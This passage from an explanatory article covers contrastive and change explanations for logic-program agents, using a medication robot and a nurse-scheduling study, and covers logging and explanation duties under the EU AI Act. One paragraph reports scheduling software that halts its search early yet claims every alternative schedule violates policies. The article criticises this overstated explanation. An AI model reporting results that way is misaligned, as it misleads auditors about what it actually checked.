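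The same method would pick out "allergic" in the medication program, because the allergy both supports the prohibition and defeats the permission. The method also works if the auditor asks only "Why forbidden?" Argumentation records which arguments conflict, so Borg and Bex can use those that conflict with the fact as the foil.

### A survey of nurse-schedule explanations

In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan tried contrastive explanations on people. Their agent draws up a hospital's nursing schedule under 20 policies written in AOPL. One forbids understaffing a shift, another requires a nurse's weekly days off to be consecutive, and the other 18 are nurses' preferences. Understaffing adds 5 penalty points plus one for each missing nurse, and every other violation adds 3. The agent looks for the schedule with the fewest penalty points.

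A user picks a question from a template, such as why Zelda has 3 February off. The software adds a constraint that rules out this day off, runs the program again and reads the new penalties. Every schedule without that day off breaks the policy that Zelda's first weekly day off should be a Saturday, so the software gives that policy as the reason.

In the other example, the question is why Howard does not have the day shift on 8 February. Howard has no preferences, so the solver has to search through everybody else's. The software stops it after five seconds, before it has finished, and uses the latest schedule found, in which Yanni works a night shift instead of her preferred day shift. The software then explains that every possible schedule with Howard on the day shift would violate policies, and notes that other schedules might violate different ones. But an unfinished search cannot rule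 out a schedule that gives Howard the day shift without violating any policy, so an auditor should be told that the solver stopped early.

Twelve people read both explanations and answered three questions about each:

| Answer | Zelda | Howard |
|---|---|---|
| It makes sense | 9 | 9 |
| It makes sense, but only after rereading | 2 | 3 |
| It does not make sense | 1 | 0 |
| Understood it well (4 or 5 out of 5) | 11 | 10 |
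| Too little information | 3 | 5 |
| The right amount of information | 8 | 7 |
| Too much information | 1 | 0 |

One participant wanted all the reasons for the decision about Howard instead of the note. The results suggest that most readers can follow explanations of this form. They are weak evidence for anything more, because the group was small, the survey included no other form of explanation for comparison, and the participants rated their own understanding. The survey also did not test whether the explanations help readers notice when a decision is wrong, which is an auditor's task.

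### Why did the verdict change?

None of these methods compares two moments, but one can build an explanation of change for the medication program from its answer sets:

1. List the facts and rules that somebody added or deleted between the two runs.
2. For each rule, check whether its conditions held in the old answer set and whether they hold in the new one.
3. Keep only the changes on which the verdict depends, directly or through other rules.

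Leaving aside the entry for the dose itself, the comparison between 9:00 and 9:20 looks like this:

| | 9:00 | 9:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | prescribed | prescribed, allergic |
| Prohibition rule | inactive, no "allergic" | active |
| Permission rule | active | blocked by the prohibition |
| Call rule | inactive, no prohibition | active |

Step 3 drops the call rule because the permission does not depend on it. In words, the explanation is: "The program permitted the drug at 9:00 because there was a prescription and no record of an allergy. An allergy entry arrived at 9:20. There was no record of desensitisation, so the entry activated the prohibition, which blocked the permission."

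If the hospital has removed the exception for desensitised patients, the two fact bases may be identical, and a tool that compares only facts would then find no difference. The explanation in this case consists of the old rule, the new rule and the date of the change.

#### When several facts change at once

When several entries have arrived, the auditor needs to know which of them mattered. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2025), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, address this for arguments that have numerical strengths and can support as well as attack each other. They explain why the ranking of two arguments changed after an update, and distinguish three kinds of explanation:

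- A set of changes is sufficient if making only those changes would already have altered the ranking.
- It is counterfactual if it is sufficient and undoing it, while keeping the other changes, restores the old ranking.
- It is necessary if it is a minimal sufficient set that overlaps with every other sufficient set.

In their example, an agent chooses between buying a commodity (strength 1) and selling it (strength 5). A market condition of strength 1 supports buying and attacks selling, so selling scores higher, with 5 − 1 = 4 against 1 + 1 = 2 for buying. Then the condition's strength rises to 2, an objection to selling appears with strength 3, and a new argument of strength 1 attacks the condition and supports the objection. This leaves the condition at 2 − 1 = 1 and the objection at 3 + 1 = 4. Buying now scores higher, with 1 + 1 = 2 against 5 − 1 − 4 = 0 for selling.

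The stronger condition alone would have produced a tie at 3, and the objection alone would have put buying ahead by 2 to 1, so each is sufficient to change the ranking. Only the objection is counterfactual, because selling would still lead by 4 to 2 without it, whereas restoring the condition's old strength gives a tie at 1. At least one of the two was needed to change the ranking, so the necessary set contains both.

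The definitions carry over to verdicts. Suppose the hospital also forbids drugs from a recalled batch:

```
forbidden(give) :- recalled.
```

The fact base contains "prescribed", and three entries arrive during the day: "allergic", "desensitised" and "recalled". Running the program on each selection of them gives these verdicts:

| Entries added | Verdict on giving the drug |
|---|---|
| allergic | forbidden |
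| desensitised | permitted |
| recalled | forbidden |
| allergic, desensitised | permitted |
| allergic, recalled | forbidden |
| desensitised, recalled | forbidden |
| all three | forbidden |

The allergy and the recall are each sufficient to reverse the permission. But only the recall is a counterfactual explanation, because without it the desensitisation would offset the allergy and the drug would be permitted. A tool that reported any minimal sufficient set might name the allergy, and the auditor would spend her time on an entry that makes no difference to the final verdict. The counterfactual explanation is therefore better for deciding what to correct.

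Without the desensitisation, the allergy and the recall would each forbid the drug independently. Neither would then be a counterfactual explanation by itself, because the auditor would have to undo both to restore the permission.

Kampik and colleagues provide software for finding such explanations and argue that the approach also applies to argumentation without numerical strengths. They illustrate the approach with simple examples but have not evaluated it in a real application.

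### A reversal between two identical verdicts

Suppose a clerk records "allergic" at 9:20 and "desensitised" at 11:00, with no recall. The program permits the drug at 9:00, forbids it from 9:20 to 11:00, and permits it again at noon. A dose given at 10:00 would break the prohibition, but an auditor who compares only the 9:00 and noon states finds no reversal. For those two states, the definitions of Kampik and colleagues return the empty set because there is no change to explain.

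The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the program forbids the drug because of an allergy, a clerk deletes the allergy entry by mistake at 10:00, and a colleague restores it at 10:30. The program forbids the drug at 9:30 and at 11:00, but between 10:00 and 10:30 it permits a dose that could harm the patient.

To find such intervals, the auditor has to replay the entries in the order the robot received them and run the program after each one. Twenty entries require 21 runs, including one on the original fact base, while testing every subset of them would take about a million. If two entries arrived in one message and the robot added both before running the program, the replay should treat them as a single step, because the robot never derived the verdict in between.

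Such an interval may also exist only in the records. If the patient was desensitised last year but the clerk entered it late, the drug was safe at 10:00 even though the program forbade it. A bitemporal record lets the auditor distinguish this case from one in which the desensitisation took place at 11:00.

### What "not allergic" can mean

Graphs and proof trees both stop at a missing fact without showing why it is missing. The graph for the 9:00 permission ends with "allergic: false (no rule or fact)", and the s(CASP) tree ends with "not allergic". The patient may have tested negative or never been tested. Someone may also have recorded an allergy, but the record never reached the robot or a clerk later deleted it. The program derives the same permission in every case, but the auditor should judge these cases very differently.

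A negative test is the easiest to establish because it leaves a dated result. To show that nobody tested the patient, the auditor has to rely on the lack of a test record, but the patient could have been tested and the record lost.

An auditor can detect lost messages if the laboratory numbers every message it sends to the robot. If the robot has numbers 1 to 212 without a gap, none of those messages was lost on the way. If number 187 is missing, the auditor knows which message to trace. Numbering does not reveal tests at other hospitals, or a message that the laboratory should have sent but did not. To handle deletions, the system should mark an entry as withdrawn, with a name and a time, instead of erasing it.

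### What the log needs

To answer all three of the auditor's questions, the log has to contain:

- every fact the program used, with its source, the time somebody recorded it, the time it reached the robot and the time of any withdrawal;
- the version of the rules, including closure rules and preferences, and the settings by which the system turns answer sets into a verdict;
- the answer sets, and the one on which the agent acted if there were several;
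- the missing facts on which the verdict relied, with the source that the robot consulted for each and the age of its copy.

An auditor with the facts and the rules can recompute the medication program's answer set, because the program has only one for each fact base. Storing the answer set is still useful, because a mismatch between the stored and recomputed versions reveals a fault in the software or a change to the log. If a program has several answer sets, an auditor cannot tell which one the agent chose unless the choice was stored. Recomputation shows that the permission relied on "not allergic", but it does not show whether the robot had consulted the laboratory or an old copy of its records.

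For the dose at 9:10, such a log would show that the robot relied on the absence of an allergy entry without checking again before it acted, and that the laboratory's entry took 15 minutes to reach it. The auditor could conclude that the rules worked as written and that the delay and the missing recheck were at fault.

Such logs still leave out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, times, versions and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. In the hospital, "nurse_told" may record that the robot placed a call, but not whether the nurse understood the message or had the authority to stop the treatment.

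### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act contains a duty to keep logs and a right to an explanation, both for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and Annex I lists product laws under which AI in a product can be high-risk. Being rule-based does not exempt a logic program. A new annex that classifies AI systems for the bodies that assess them has a code for symbolic, expert and knowledge-based systems.

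The European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out a logging duty that requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* gives the purposes of these records: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation by the organisation that uses it. This general wording does not mention missing facts or negative conditions, so a hospital could record every input and output and still be unable to tell an auditor why there was no allergy entry.

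The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. According to the National Law Review, the 2028 date covers medical devices, which could include the medication robot.

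Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital that keeps revising its rules would have to judge when a revision counts as a significant design change.

Article 86, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, gives a right to an explanation to people affected by a decision that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a permission depended on a missing allergy entry, that absence is surely one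 of the main elements. But the article does not expressly require an explanation of why a verdict changed, and it does not cover a robot that is high-risk only as a medical device.

It is less clear when this right starts to matter. The general starting date of 2 August 2026 applies to it, because the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply until December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. An organisation could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. Data-protection law may help some people in the meantime. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that the right in Article 86 matters only where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not already provide one.

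The minimum retention period for logs may cause more trouble than the starting date. According to *Record-Keeping*, a guide to the Act by the company BAUER GROUP, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months. If a test reveals an old allergy a year after the dose, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months can no longer show which facts the robot had when it acted.
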